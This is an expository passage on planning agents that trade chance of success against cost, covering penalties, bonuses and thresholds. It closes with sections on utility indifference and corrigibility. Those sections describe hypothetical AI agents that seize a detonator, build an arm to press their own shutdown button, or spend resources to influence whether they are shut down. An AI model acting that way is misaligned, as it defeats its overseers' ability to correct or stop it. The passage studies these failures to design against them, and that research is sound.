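Defenders of the ranking can accept the theorem but deny that it is an objection. If failure is infinitely bad, any reduction in its probability is worth any finite cost, so the theorem merely follows from what the designer assumed. Kolobov and colleagues use the ranking only where no finite penalty could match the loss, as on Everest. They propose a finite penalty for losses that can be priced, such as the value of a ticket to a missed concert.

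The amount an agent can spend on a small improvement in its chance of success is also limited in any particular problem. If a robot's battery holds 100 units of charge, the robot can never spend more than 100 units on such an improvement. In such a case, the designer may prefer a simple rule to arguing about how much charge a percentage point of success is worth. A sufficiently large finite penalty would give the same ranking, but the designer would have to work out how large it must be.

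In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs*, Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025) defend strict priorities for safety-critical machines because one hazardous step can be unacceptable however efficient the rest of the route is. They require the agent to complete its mission with probability 1. The agent then compares the policies that do so on several costs in a fixed order. These costs may include the worst single step and the total distance.

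Their work also shows that an agent with strict priorities may never reach its goal. Once it has taken a step with a cost of 3, further steps costing up to 3 do not increase its worst cost, so it can go in circles without worsening that score. This resembles the waiting trap, and Zhang and colleagues remove the problem by limiting the number of steps.

But their method applies only if some policy is certain to succeed. That supports walking to the bridge, where the extra cost makes success certain, but not accepting nine more units of cost for the careful route in the crossing example, which still fails one time in ten. The defense is convincing for a loss that no saving in cost could make up for, but much weaker for an ordinary goal that the designer has placed first because no other number was available.

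### Setting a threshold for success

A compromise is to require a minimum probability of success and choose the lowest-cost policy that meets it. In an early version, *Epsilon-Safe Planning* (2013), the user chooses ε and the planner looks for a plan that reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − ε. The planner uses the likelihoods of different results to decide which contingencies its plan needs to cover. With ε = 0.2, both routes in the crossing example meet the requirement, so a planner that also minimizes cost takes the quick one.

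A threshold can make choosing at random worthwhile. Suppose the agent needs a success probability of at least 0.85. Only Careful meets this on its own, at a cost of 10. If the agent tosses a coin between Careful and Quick, it succeeds with probability 0.85 at an average cost of 5.5. Grover and colleagues find the same effect for an attacker. They ask how many disturbances, such as gusts that blow a drone off course, would push a policy's chance of success down to a set level. In one of their examples, the attack with the lowest average number of disturbances, 1.1, always disturbs the first decision and disturbs a later one with probability 0.2.

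Grover and colleagues also distinguish two cases that a single infinite cost would merge. If the attacker's goal is unachievable because no attack could succeed, they mark the policy as unbreakable with a special symbol. If an attack could succeed but its cost is infinite because it would take infinitely many disturbances, they use a different symbol and rank such policies by how frequent the disturbances would have to be.

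A designer who sets a threshold must also decide what the agent should do when no policy can meet it. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, address this problem for learning agents, such as a warehouse vehicle that has to reach a loading dock without hitting anyone and should use little battery power. In states where some policy can meet the threshold p, the agent minimizes cost while keeping its chance of success at least p. In other states, it tries to raise that chance. In the crossing example, a threshold of 0.95 is out of reach, so the agent would ignore cost and take the careful route.

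Their agent cannot calculate its chance of success exactly, so it learns a lower bound. Because the bound discounts later success, it becomes very loose when the goal is far away. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that is certain to reach the goal after 100 steps gets a bound of only about 0.37. Pan and colleagues correct for this by estimating the average discount on successful attempts, which makes the result more useful but no longer a guaranteed bound. In simulated control tasks, their method had lower costs and met the threshold more consistently than the methods they compared it with.

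An agent with a success threshold p accepts any added cost for any increase in its chance of success up to p, but no added cost to raise it further. If p is 0.5 and the agent may choose at random, the lowest-cost policy that meets the threshold in the crossing example is to take the quick route with probability 0.625 and otherwise stay. This succeeds exactly half the time at an average cost of 0.625, although always taking the quick route would succeed with probability 0.8 at a cost of 1.

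Crispino and colleagues describe a relative standard instead. A rule has α-strong priority if it never ranks a policy above an alternative when the policy's chance of success is less than α times the alternative's. The lexicographic ranking has α = 1. In the crossing example, the chance of success is 0.8 for Quick and 0.9 for Careful, a ratio of about 0.89, so a rule with α = 0.9 could not choose Quick, but one with α = 0.85 could. They name two criteria that can guarantee any chosen α from 0 to 1, one of which is a relaxed form of the 2017 ranking.

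The relative standard adapts to difficult goals. If the best available chance is 0.01, no option meets an absolute threshold of 0.9, but a relative standard with α = 0.9 requires only a chance of at least 0.009. In the flood, when every option has a chance of zero, the ratio is undefined and the standard excludes nothing.

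## Giving failure a finite value

An agent that ranks success first may accept any cost for a tiny improvement in its chances, because the ranking doesn't measure how bad failure is. The obvious alternative is to give failure a finite value. Planning researchers have done this by adding a penalty for failure in the same units as the costs, and by converting costs into utilities between fixed limits and adding a bonus for success.

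### A penalty for failing

Let D be the penalty for an attempt that fails. An option that succeeds with probability p then has an expected cost of its ordinary cost plus (1 − p)·D. For the crossing example, this gives

Careful: 10 + 0.1·D

Quick: 1 + 0.2·D

Stay: D

| D | Careful | Quick | Stay | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | 1.2 | 1 | Stay |
| 10 | 11 | 3 | 10 | Quick |
| 90 | 19 | 19 | 90 | Careful or Quick |
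| 200 | 30 | 41 | 200 | Careful |

Stay has the lowest expected cost when D is below 1.25, Quick when D is between 1.25 and 90, and Careful when D is above 90. Quick and Careful tie at D = 90 because each percentage point of success is then worth 0.9 units, and Careful adds ten points for nine more units.

A designer could instead leave failure at zero and give the agent a prize of D for success. An option's expected utility is then p·D − C. With the penalty it is

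−(1 − p)·D − C = p·D − C − D

which is lower by D for every option. If D is 100, the prize gives utilities of 80, 79 and 0 for Careful, Quick and Stay, and the penalty gives −20, −21 and −100. The order and the gaps are the same. Valuing failure at zero and valuing it at −100 are thus the same decision with a different starting point for the scale, as long as the value of success moves by the same amount. This is safe because the agent receives D exactly once per attempt, unlike the payments per minute in the waterfall example.

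The size of D matters much more than its sign, and it is easy to measure the wrong loss. Kolobov and colleagues describe someone who remembers only on the day that they have an expensive ticket for a concert in another city. A private jet would almost certainly arrive in time. A regular airline costs far less, but the traveler may miss the connection and so the concert. They first set the loss at the ticket price, so they think a rational person would take the airline. But the traveler has already paid for the ticket, and attending will not recover the money. Their later description of D, as the pleasure the person gives up by not going, is a better measure. That pleasure could be worth much more or much less than the ticket price.

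The designer must also decide whether D includes what the agent spent on the failed attempt. Suppose a factory can fill an order with a process that costs $500 and works with probability 0.95, or with one that costs $100 and works with probability 0.9. If it pays for the process only when it works, and otherwise loses D, the expected costs are

0.95·500 + 0.05·D = 475 + 0.05·D

0.9·100 + 0.1·D = 90 + 0.1·D

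The expected costs of the two processes are equal at D = 7,700. A factory that loses $5,000 on an unfilled order should use the cheaper process, and one that loses $20,000 should use the more reliable one. If the factory pays for the process even when it fails, the expected costs are 500 + 0.05·D and 100 + 0.1·D, and the choice changes at D = 8,000.

### The right to give up

The simplest approach in a longer problem is to impose the penalty D when the agent enters a dead end and then stop. Kolobov and colleagues point out that the planner may not know in advance which states are dead ends. They also found that this rule can make a state from which the agent might still succeed look worse than a dead end.

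In their example, a state has a single action, which costs ε·(D + 1), reaches the goal with a small probability ε and otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost of the state is

ε·(D + 1) + (1 − ε)·D = D + ε

but the dead end costs only D. With D = 100 and ε = 0.01, the two costs are 100.01 and 100.

The difference can be much larger. Suppose D is 10 and the agent may end up on a sandbank, where its only option is a swim that costs 20 and succeeds one time in ten. The sandbank then has an expected cost of 20 + 0.9·10 = 29. An agent drifting towards it would do better to go over the waterfall, which costs 10, so a penalty meant to discourage failure would lead the agent to choose certain failure over a one-in-ten chance of success.

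Kolobov and colleagues say that increasing D cannot solve this, since the state in their example always costs ε more than the dead end, but that is true only because they make the cost of the action increase with D. If the swim from the sandbank still costs 20, the sandbank becomes better than a dead end once D is above 200. Increasing D still doesn't remove the difficulty in general, because for any value of D, a problem can contain some other attempt that costs too much for its chance of success.

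Their solution is to let the agent give up in any state by paying D. The cost of a state s then satisfies

J(s) = min{D, min over actions a of [C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a)·J(s′)]}

where C(s, a) is the cost of action a in state s. The sandbank now costs 10, the same as a dead end, and the agent no longer has a reason to prefer the waterfall. The limit of D applies only to future costs. An agent that fails on the careful route has already paid 10 and then pays D, for a total of 10 + D.

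This change turns the problem into an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem, in which giving up is an action that costs D and always leads to the goal. Because the agent can give up at any time, some policy is certain to "reach the goal" from every state, and the standard planning methods work again. The planner also does not have to identify dead ends, because their estimated costs now stop rising at D, whereas they grew without limit when failure had infinite cost. Kolobov and colleagues note that a planning package from 2005 already let users set D and applied this rule, although nobody had worked out the theory.

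A cost of D no longer shows whether the goal is unachievable from a given state or achievable only at a cost above D. The agent gives up in both cases, so the distinction does not affect its choice, but it would matter to an engineer deciding whether to build a bridge or look for a lower-cost route.

### How large the penalty must be

If one option costs more than another but is also more likely to succeed, the agent prefers it when

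D > (difference in cost)/(difference in success probability).

For Careful and Quick, the threshold is 9/0.1 = 90. Kolobov and colleagues state a theorem that every problem with finitely many states and actions has a finite threshold, and that for any D above it, the best policies are the same as under the ranking that puts success first and cost second. A large enough penalty makes even a small increase in the risk of failure outweigh anything the agent could save.

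At or below the threshold, the penalty guarantees much less. In an example from Kolobov and colleagues, one action costs 3 and is certain to reach the goal, while another costs 1 and reaches it half the time. If the penalty D is 4, the second action has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5·4 = 3, so the agent is indifferent between the two. They explain that, with the penalty, the probability of success matters only through its effect on expected cost. This is a problem if the designer wanted to put success first, but it is the right result if the designer values success at 4, because the risky action gives up half of that value and saves 2.

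The theorem also needs a qualification about ties. Kolobov and colleagues' own ranking breaks ties by the average cost of successful attempts, whereas the penalty model counts what the agent spends on failed attempts too. In the earlier example with the boat and the raft, both succeed with probability 0.8. For any D above 90, the agent wades if the raft drifts to the island, and the expected costs are

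Boat: 5 + 0.2·D

Raft: 2 + 0.4·(10 + 0.5·D) = 6 + 0.2·D

The agent takes the boat however large D is, but the 2012 ranking chooses the raft. Increasing D cannot change this because both policies fail equally often. A large penalty therefore reproduces the 2017 version of the ranking instead. The published proof is only a sketch and covers policies that differ in their chance of success. Freire and Delgado prove a narrower result that avoids the problem. They show that a large enough D favors the policy more likely to succeed and, between two policies certain to succeed, the one that costs less.

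The threshold also varies by problem. For any D fixed in advance, Freire and Delgado construct a problem in which the more reliable policy costs more than D, so the agent prefers the policy less likely to succeed. Crispino proves that no finite D can guarantee the agent even a small fraction of the best available chance of success. If the only route to the goal costs more than D, the agent does at least as well by giving up.

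Both results are correct, but they are objections only to using D as a substitute for strict priority. An agent whose goal is worth 1,000 units should give up if reaching it would cost 1,200. A designer who has an actual value for success doesn't need D to exceed the threshold and has no reason to want the same D for a concert and a reactor shutdown.

### Experiments with the penalty

Kolobov and colleagues compared the penalty with their two-stage method on 21 problems from planning competitions, and the penalty was at least ten times faster. Six problems came from Exploding Blocks World, a block-stacking domain, and fifteen from Drive. Most had dead ends that no policy could avoid with certainty. After inspecting each problem, Kolobov and colleagues set D to 500 for all of them, and the resulting policies were also optimal under the ranking.

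A moderate penalty D could have made the speed comparison too favorable. A planner that starts with a cost estimate of 0 for a dead end and adds 1 at each update needs D updates to reach the right value. Kolobov and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with D = 500,000,000, and the running times changed by at most a factor of 1.5. A separate program in the planner recognized most dead ends and immediately set their cost to D. Without this program and the other initial estimates, planning took orders of magnitude longer. A very large penalty is thus practical if the planner can recognize most dead ends early.

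The results support guessing a large D as a practical shortcut, but they don't provide a way to check the guess. Kolobov and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose a value above the threshold. They could confirm that 500 was large enough because they had also solved the problems by the slower method.

### A bonus for reaching the goal

Freire and Delgado wanted a parameter that would work without prior knowledge of the problem. In their model, which they call GUBS, the utility of an attempt with total cost C is

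U = u(C) + K if the agent reaches the goal

U = u(C) if it does not

where K is a fixed bonus. The function u decreases as the cost increases but always stays between a lowest value Umin and a highest value Umax. An agent that never reaches the goal continues to incur costs forever, so the attempt has infinite cost and utility Umin. Infinite cost therefore becomes the lowest point on a finite scale, and expected utilities stay finite too. With u(C) = g^C, as in the earlier discounting formula, Umin is 0 and Umax is 1.

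If K is greater than Umax − Umin, every success is better than every failure, because a success has a utility of at least Umin + K and a failure has at most Umax. For g^C, any K above 1 is enough in every problem. If costs are unlimited, no fixed D guarantees this, because a success that costs more than D is worse than failing at zero cost.

This condition concerns single outcomes, but the agent has to choose between gambles. Suppose policy A succeeds with probability P and policy B with a lower probability P′. A's expected utility is at least Umin + K·P. B's is highest if all its successes are free, which gives

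Umin + P′·(Umax − Umin + K).

The agent can therefore prefer B only if

P′/P > K/(Umax − Umin + K).

With g^C and K = 1, the right-hand side is 1/2, so the agent would never choose a policy with less than half the success probability of an available alternative, whatever the costs. Freire and Delgado also compare a policy that succeeds with probability 0.9 at a cost of 1,000 with one that succeeds with probability 0.89 at a cost of 1. The ratio of the probabilities is 0.89/0.9 = 89/90, so any K above 89 makes the agent choose the first policy, even if its cost were far higher.

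Crispino turns the formula around to find the K that guarantees a chosen ratio α:

K ≥ α·(Umax − Umin)/(1 − α).

For g^C, a ratio of 0.9 requires K = 9 and a ratio of 0.99 requires K = 99. A ratio of 1 would require an infinite K, or a u that ignores cost.

In the crossing example with g = 0.9, the expected utilities are

Careful: 0.9·(0.9^10 + K) ≈ 0.314 + 0.9·K

Quick: 0.8·(0.9 + K) = 0.72 + 0.8·K

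Stay: 0

The agent takes the careful route once K exceeds about 4.06. The general bound guarantees this only for K of at least 8, because it allows for the worst possible costs. With K = 0, the model reduces to discounting alone, and the agent takes the quick route.

These figures assign infinite cost to every failure. In the crossing example, the agent stops incurring costs once it fails, so the designer has to impose that infinite cost. If failures counted at their actual cost, Stay would have a utility of 0.9^0 = 1. The agent would then stay for K below 0.125 and take the careful route only for K above about 5.51. The guarantee about ratios would also fail. With K = 2, a very high-cost route with a 0.3 chance of success would have a utility of about 0.6, less than that of staying. Crispino therefore requires every step outside the goal to have a positive cost, which gives every failed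 attempt an infinite cost.

As a result, the agent doesn't care how much it spends on attempts that fail. Crispino also proves that for any K above zero, the agent prefers a policy with some chance of reaching the goal to a policy with none, so it never gives up on a remote chance, however expensive. A penalty limits what the agent will spend to reach the goal, so an agent with D = 100 would give up rather than spend more than 100 units. The bonus instead limits how large a share of its chance of success the agent will sacrifice to save money.

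### The bonus on the river

Freire and Delgado tested the bonus, the penalty and discounted costs on a smaller version of their river problem, 5 squares wide and 100 long. The agent starts near the waterfall, and crossing by the bridge takes 201 moves. Depending on the version, each move in the water has a 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 probability of carrying the agent downstream instead of in its chosen direction. They used u(C) = e^(−0.1·C), with 83 values of K from 0 to 30, 72 values of D from 1 to 10,000 and 16 discount factors.

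With K = 1, the agent's chance of success was above 0.96 in all three currents, far higher than the 0.5 that the general bound guarantees. In the two weaker currents, all three methods offered similar combinations of average cost and chance of success. In the strongest current, the bonus gave a lower chance of success than the other two methods for the same average cost.

Freire and Delgado explain this by describing their utility function as risk-averse. But the function is the discounting curve with g at about 0.905, which, as shown earlier, makes an agent favor gambles on cost. Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019) correct the label in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, where they describe the same function as risk-prone, as does Crispino.

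The explanation seems right once the sign is reversed. An agent that likes gambles over cost will sometimes accept a higher average cost, and the experiment compared the methods by average cost. The combinations improved when Freire and Delgado lowered the coefficient from 0.1 towards 0.01, making the curve straighter.

A different choice of u would not avoid this entirely. A curve that gets steeper as costs rise, or even keeps the same slope, eventually falls below any lower limit. If costs can grow without limit, a bounded u must therefore flatten out somewhere, and the agent will favor some gambles in that range. A designer who knows the highest possible cost can use a straight line. If no attempt can cost more than 100, u(C) = 1 − C/100 stays between 0 and 1. If failures also count at their actual cost, the bonus K equals the penalty D divided by 100. Careful overtakes Quick at K = 0.9,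 which corresponds to D = 90.

### When past spending changes the choice

Under the penalty, money already spent adds the same amount to the cost of every option and cancels out. Under the bonus, it can change the agent's decision. Freire and colleagues show that if the agent has already spent C and follows a fixed policy from then on, its expected utility is

g^C·V + K·P

where V is the expected value of g raised to the remaining cost, with failures counted as zero, and P is the probability of success. With no bonus, g^C multiplies the utility of every option by the same factor and has no effect on the choice. With a bonus, past spending shrinks the part of the formula that depends on cost and leaves K·P unchanged.

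Suppose the agent has to travel to the river before crossing it, with g = 0.9 and K = 1. It takes the quick route if it has spent 13 units on the way, but the careful one if it has spent 14, because by then the difference between costs of 1 and 10 has too little effect on its utility. Doubling K makes it switch about 6.6 units earlier.

This resembles the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people continue a project because of what they have already spent on it. But it is consistent with expected-utility theory, because the utility function applies to the total cost and another unit matters less when the total is high. Whether it makes sense depends on the goal. A person may care little about one more hour at the end of a long journey, but a company that has already spent $1 million still has a use for the next $1,000.

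The dependence on past spending also makes planning harder, because the agent needs an action for each combination of state and amount spent. Freire and colleagues prove that when u is exponential and costs are whole numbers, a finite list of these actions is enough, because the best policy stops changing once spending passes a level they call Cmax. Above that level, the best policy maximizes the chance of success and breaks ties by cost, measured by expected g^C. Their exact method finds this policy first, then works backwards from Cmax to zero to find the best action in each state for each lower amount.

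The tests used rivers 50 and 100 squares long, where the agent could slip off the bank at each step with probability 0.01, so no route was certain to succeed. K was 1, and Cmax was 44 and 123, respectively. The tests compared the bonus with the policy used above Cmax, which puts success first.

| River length | Method | Chance of success | Average cost when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Success first | 0.921 | 47.8 |
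| 50 | Bonus | 0.917 | 38.7 |
| 100 | Success first | 0.961 | 94.0 |
| 100 | Bonus | 0.959 | 61.6 |

On the longer river, the agent gave up 0.002 of its chance of success to cut its average cost by about a third. Most people would probably accept that trade for an ordinary journey. Storing the full list of actions can take a lot of memory, but a policy that changed at only five levels of spending came close to the best result on both rivers.

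Because Cmax exists, the objection to strict priority also returns when costs are high. Crispino gives an example with u(C) = e^(−0.4·C). One policy is certain to succeed at a cost of 1,000,001, and another costs 1 but fails once in a million attempts. The agent chooses the certain policy only if K is above about 670,000, so with K = 1 it sensibly saves the million units. But if the second policy costs 50 instead of 1, its cost utility falls to about 0.000000002, and the agent chooses the certain policy for any K above about 0.002. With K = 1, it now accepts nearly a million units of extra cost to remove a one-in-a-million risk.

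Crispino is right that the bonus lets the agent give up a small chance of success for a large reduction in cost, which strict priority never allows. But the agent does this only when the lower-cost policy is on the steep part of the curve. A smaller coefficient would extend that part, so the designer needs some idea of typical costs to choose the coefficient. The guarantee about success ratios holds without this knowledge, but it doesn't ensure a reasonable trade-off between success and cost.

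### Choosing the bonus

Crispino later made the bonus easier to use by developing a search method that can avoid examining the whole problem. It did better than the simpler 2019 method when good initial estimates were available or the problem was very large, but the 2019 method was sometimes better in other cases. Both methods calculate a complete policy before the agent acts.

Crispino and colleagues then proposed a method for agents that plan as they go. From its current state, the agent simulates many runs and adds each run's cost to the cost so far to get a total, C. It gives the run a utility of u(C), plus K if the run reached the goal, and takes the action with the highest average utility. In tests on the river problem and two other standard planning problems, the method was sometimes faster than the exact ones, but its choices are only approximate. The relaxed 2017 ranking, *α-MCMP*,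 offers the same kind of guarantee about success ratios without a utility function for cost.

A designer may find it easier to state the lowest acceptable chance of success than to choose K. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2025), in *Compromis entre sécurité et efficacité*, derive a value of K from such a threshold. Let T be the threshold and P* the highest achievable chance of success, where T is below P*. If Umin is 0, every K above

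(T·B − P*·S)/(P* − T)

guarantees a chance of success of at least T. Here S is the average of u(C) over successful attempts under the policy that puts success first. B is the utility of the lowest cost at which any run could reach the goal. To find that cost, the planner treats every possible result of an action as if the agent could choose it, and then looks for the shortest path.

In the crossing example with g = 0.9, P* is 0.9, S is 0.9^10, or about 0.349, and B is 0.9. For a threshold of 0.85, the formula gives

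(0.85·0.9 − 0.9·0.349)/(0.9 − 0.85) ≈ 9.02.

Crispino's general formula uses no information about costs, so it would require K = 17 for the same guarantee, although any K above 4.06 would be enough. If the threshold is 0.8, which the quick route already meets, the formula gives K = 4.06. For any K above that, the agent takes the careful route, at ten times the necessary cost.

Roche and colleagues observed the same excess caution in their experiment. They used a river 5 squares wide and 15 long, with a 0.4 chance of drifting downstream at each move in the water. The agent could only swim straight across, so a policy was a choice of where to enter the river, and they could calculate each policy's exact chance of success. Their method met every threshold, but its policies were more cautious than the most efficient policies that met the same thresholds.

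The agent also never entered the water at row 14, the last row before the bridge. Reaching that row from the start takes 12 moves, and for thresholds above about 0.98, the required K was so large that Cmax fell below 12. The agent had therefore already passed Cmax when it reached row 14, so it put success first and walked on to the bridge. The designer had asked only for a minimum chance of success, but the bonus also made the agent more cautious the further it had walked.

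## Acting when the goal may be unachievable or there are other goals

The agent in the crossing example may not know whether anyone can cross. Suppose it assigns probability q to the only landing place on the far bank still standing, and it cannot change q. If the landing place stands, the careful route succeeds with probability 0.9 and the quick route with probability 0.8, as before. If it has collapsed, both routes fail.

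### Why the doubt can cancel out

If success is worth S and failure zero, a route that succeeds with probability r when the landing stands has expected utility

q·r·S + (1 − q)·0 = q·r·S.

That gives 0.9·q·S for Careful, 0.8·q·S for Quick and 0 for Stay. Because q multiplies all three, it doesn't change their order as long as it is above zero. An agent that puts q at one in a million takes the careful route, just as it would if it were sure of the landing. It also has no reason to pay a scout to check the far bank first. If the landing stands, it will take the careful route anyway, and if not, all three options tie, as they did in the flood.

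This also happens if failure has a finite value F other than zero, because that adds the same (1 − q)·F to every option. The result depends on the agent's choice affecting neither q nor its utility when the goal is unachievable. Discounting success by cost preserves the result too, because g^C only changes the value of successful attempts.

Subtracting costs does not. If S is 100, the expected utilities are

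Careful: 90·q − 10

Quick: 80·q − 1

Stay: 0

The agent now takes the careful route only if q is above 0.9. It takes the quick route if q is between 0.0125 and 0.9, and stays if q is below 0.0125. Its choice changes because, as on the flooded river, taking a route lowers the agent's utility even if the landing has collapsed. At q = 0.01, an agent that acted as if the goal were achievable would take the careful route, with an expected loss of 9.1.

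### Making an agent ignore a possibility

Some researchers have proposed using this effect deliberately. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call it effective disbelief. They consider an event Z whose probability the agent cannot affect, and give the agent a constant reward c whenever Z occurs. The value of a policy is then

P(Z)·c + (1 − P(Z))·(value of the policy if Z does not occur).

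Only the last factor depends on the policy, so the agent behaves exactly as it would if it believed Z was impossible. In the crossing example, Z is the collapse of the landing and c is zero.

In their example, a robot at a concert venue is meant to give wristbands to visitors who are old enough to drink, and later serves drinks. It earns 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. Half the visitors are old enough, and the robot's impression of a visitor's age is right two times in three. A human checks one visitor in a hundred, corrects any mistake and deducts 1 for it. The robot does best by giving everyone a wristband, which earns an average of 0.99 per visitor, compared with about 0.5 for going by appearance.

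Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to set the reward to zero whenever the human does not check. The robot then acts as if a check were certain, although the human checks only one visitor in a hundred. Giving a wristband to someone who looks old enough is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, and giving one to someone who looks too young is worth 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. Refusing is worth 0 in both cases, so the robot gives wristbands to visitors who look old enough and refuses those who look too young.

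The idea goes back to Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a person ready to blow it up if it turns against its makers. A capable AI would try to take control of the detonator. It would have no reason to if it valued being blown up as much as defecting successfully. But to make the two equal, the designers would need to know the utility the AI assigns to defecting, and Armstrong points out that if they knew that utility, they would just set it to zero or minus infinity.

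His solution uses a chance event X with two outcomes, 0 and 1. Worlds in which X is 0 keep their original utility u. Worlds in which X is 1 get

v = u − (average u if X = 1) + (average u if X = 0)

where both averages are over worlds with the same history up to X. Whatever the agent has done so far, the two outcomes are now worth the same to it on average, so the probability of X has no effect on its earlier decisions. The designers can then arrange for the explosives to go off if X is 1. They can do all this without understanding u.

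Armstrong recommends something like a quantum measurement for X, so that its probability stays fixed. This also keeps the formula from dividing zero by zero. If the agent discovered in advance that X could not be 0, it would be averaging u over worlds with a total probability of zero. Jeffrey's theory leaves the utility of an impossible goal undefined for the same reason.

### Bad bets and news management

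An agent that ignores a possibility also ignores what it would lose if the possibility came true. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that an agent whose reward is constant whenever a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, study a version with a shutdown button. Before anyone presses the button, the agent should pursue a normal utility function N. If someone presses it, the agent should pursue a shutdown function H, which rewards shutting down properly. To remove any motive for causing or preventing a press, they add a compensation to H that depends on the agent's earlier action a:

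E[N | no press, a] − E[H | press, a].

The expected utility of a is then E[N | no press, a], whether or not anyone presses the button. Before it learns about the button, the agent therefore acts as if nobody will press it.

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* explains this with a casino game. A gambler divides $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss decides which box the gambler gets. Before the toss, the attendant changes the amount in the blue box to match the red box. The best strategy is to put all $100 in the red box, since a gambler who puts in only $60 is certain to get $60. What the gambler puts in the blue box makes no difference. Similarly, an agent that controls a fleet of drones will not accept any loss of N to ensure that they would land safely after a shutdown, because if they would crash instead, H falls and the compensation rises by the same amount.

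The agent may also try to influence whether the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. The agent can also build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. Nobody else presses the button, so it stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, and building the arm is worth 10 to the agent. The coin still lands tails half the time, but the agent no longer counts those cases. q cancelled because the agent could not change it, but here the agent can choose which worlds to ignore.

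Armstrong's version avoids this because the agent cannot influence X. Suppose the button works only if X is 1. The agent plans as if X will be 0, but the coin is independent of X, so the agent still expects heads half the time. Both actions are therefore worth 5, and the agent gains nothing from the arm. Soares and colleagues add that the version in Armstrong's then-forthcoming paper also preserves shutdown behavior. They still object that the agent acts as if it had false beliefs and so takes bad gambles. For example, it would bet at any odds that X will be 0, however unlikely that is, because the correction to its utility makes up for the loss whenever X is 1.

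Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes another variant, in which the agent gives fixed weights to the worlds where the button is pressed and the worlds where it isn't, such as 0.25 and 0.75 respectively, whatever the real probabilities. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. If the agent commits to pressing the button exactly when the asteroid hits, it will treat the chance of a hit as 25%. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered requiring the weight on a press to equal its real probability given the chosen action, but there may be no such action. With a weight of 10%, the agent prefers to press if the asteroid hits, which makes a press 99% likely. With a weight of 99%, it prefers to press if the asteroid misses, which makes a press 1% likely. With a weight of 1%, it again prefers to press if the asteroid hits.

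### Why no version can satisfy everyone

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that these difficulties are not just flaws in particular formulas. It considers two requirements for an agent that should be indifferent to some event:

- Sane pure bets: if two actions give the event the same probability, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
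- Weak indifference: if one action has a higher expected utility than another both when the event occurs and when it does not, the agent prefers that action, even if the two actions give the event different probabilities.

In the proof's example, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent can bet on the winner. It has to send its bet to one of the two countries by courier. The courier is an eloquent peacemaker who will urge the king there to surrender, so the country he visits has only a 0.1 chance of winning. He charges a fee of 0.1 to deliver a bet against that country.

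| Courier goes to | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

If the courier goes to Northland, sane pure bets requires the agent to prefer a bet on Southland, the likely winner. But weak indifference requires it to prefer sending the courier to Southland with that bet, because that saves the fee whoever wins. With the courier going to Southland, sane pure bets favors a bet on Northland, and weak indifference then favors sending the courier to Northland with that bet. This is the first row again, so the agent's preferences form a circle. The proof constructs a similar case for any utility function that gives at least two outcomes different values.

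The agent in *Corrigibility* does not satisfy the sane pure bets condition. It would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, even if a press were almost certain. An ordinary expected-utility agent violates weak indifference instead, and will sacrifice resources to change the probability of a press.

This conflict arises only if the agent can affect the event. If every action gives the event the same probability, an action that is better whether or not the event happens also has the higher expected utility, so an ordinary agent meets both requirements. An agent that cannot change whether its goal is achievable therefore doesn't need an indifference method, which would only make it ignore real losses. The methods are more useful for events that the agent might otherwise manipulate, such as a shutdown, but the designer must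 then decide which bad bets to tolerate.

### A main goal and a side task

A second goal also prevents q from canceling. Suppose the agent has a main goal worth 100 and a side task worth 1, and has time to try only one of them. The side task is certain to succeed, and trying the main goal succeeds with probability q. (For simplicity, q now also accounts for the chance of failing at an achievable goal.) If failure is worth zero, trying the main goal has an expected utility of 100·q, so the agent tries it if q is above 0.01.

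If failing at the main goal has infinite cost, the agent has no such threshold. As in the crossing example, both options are infinitely bad unless q is exactly 1, and a gain of 1 from the side task makes no difference. Even when q is zero and the agent knows that its main goal is lost, it has no reason to prefer the side task to doing nothing.

An agent that ranks the main goal first and uses the side task only to break ties can make this last choice. It compares the pair (q, 0) for the main goal with (0, 1) for the side task, so it chooses the main goal unless q is exactly zero.

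| Chance of the main goal | Failure worth zero | Failure has infinite cost | Main goal ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Main goal | Main goal | Main goal |
| 0.5 | Main goal | No preference | Main goal |
| 0.005 | Side task | No preference | Main goal |
| One in a billion | Side task | No preference | Main goal |
| 0 | Side task | No preference | Side task |

The last two rows matter most for an agent that learns from experience, because its estimate may never reach zero. Let the agent have 1,000 days, each of which it can spend either on one attempt at the main goal or on a side task worth 1. At the start, it gives the main goal a probability of 0.5 of being achievable. If it is achievable, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1. After n failed attempts, the probability that the goal is achievable is

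0.9^n/(0.9^n + 1).

The probability that the goal is achievable is about 0.11 after 20 failures and 0.099 after 21. The next attempt then has a just under 0.01 chance of success, so an agent that values failure at zero turns to side tasks. The probability that the goal is achievable falls to about 0.00003 after 100 failures and 2·10^−46 after 1,000. Because it never reaches zero, an agent that ranks the main goal first keeps trying until the last day. If the goal was unachievable all along, this agent loses 1,000 side tasks, while the agent that values failure at zero loses 21.

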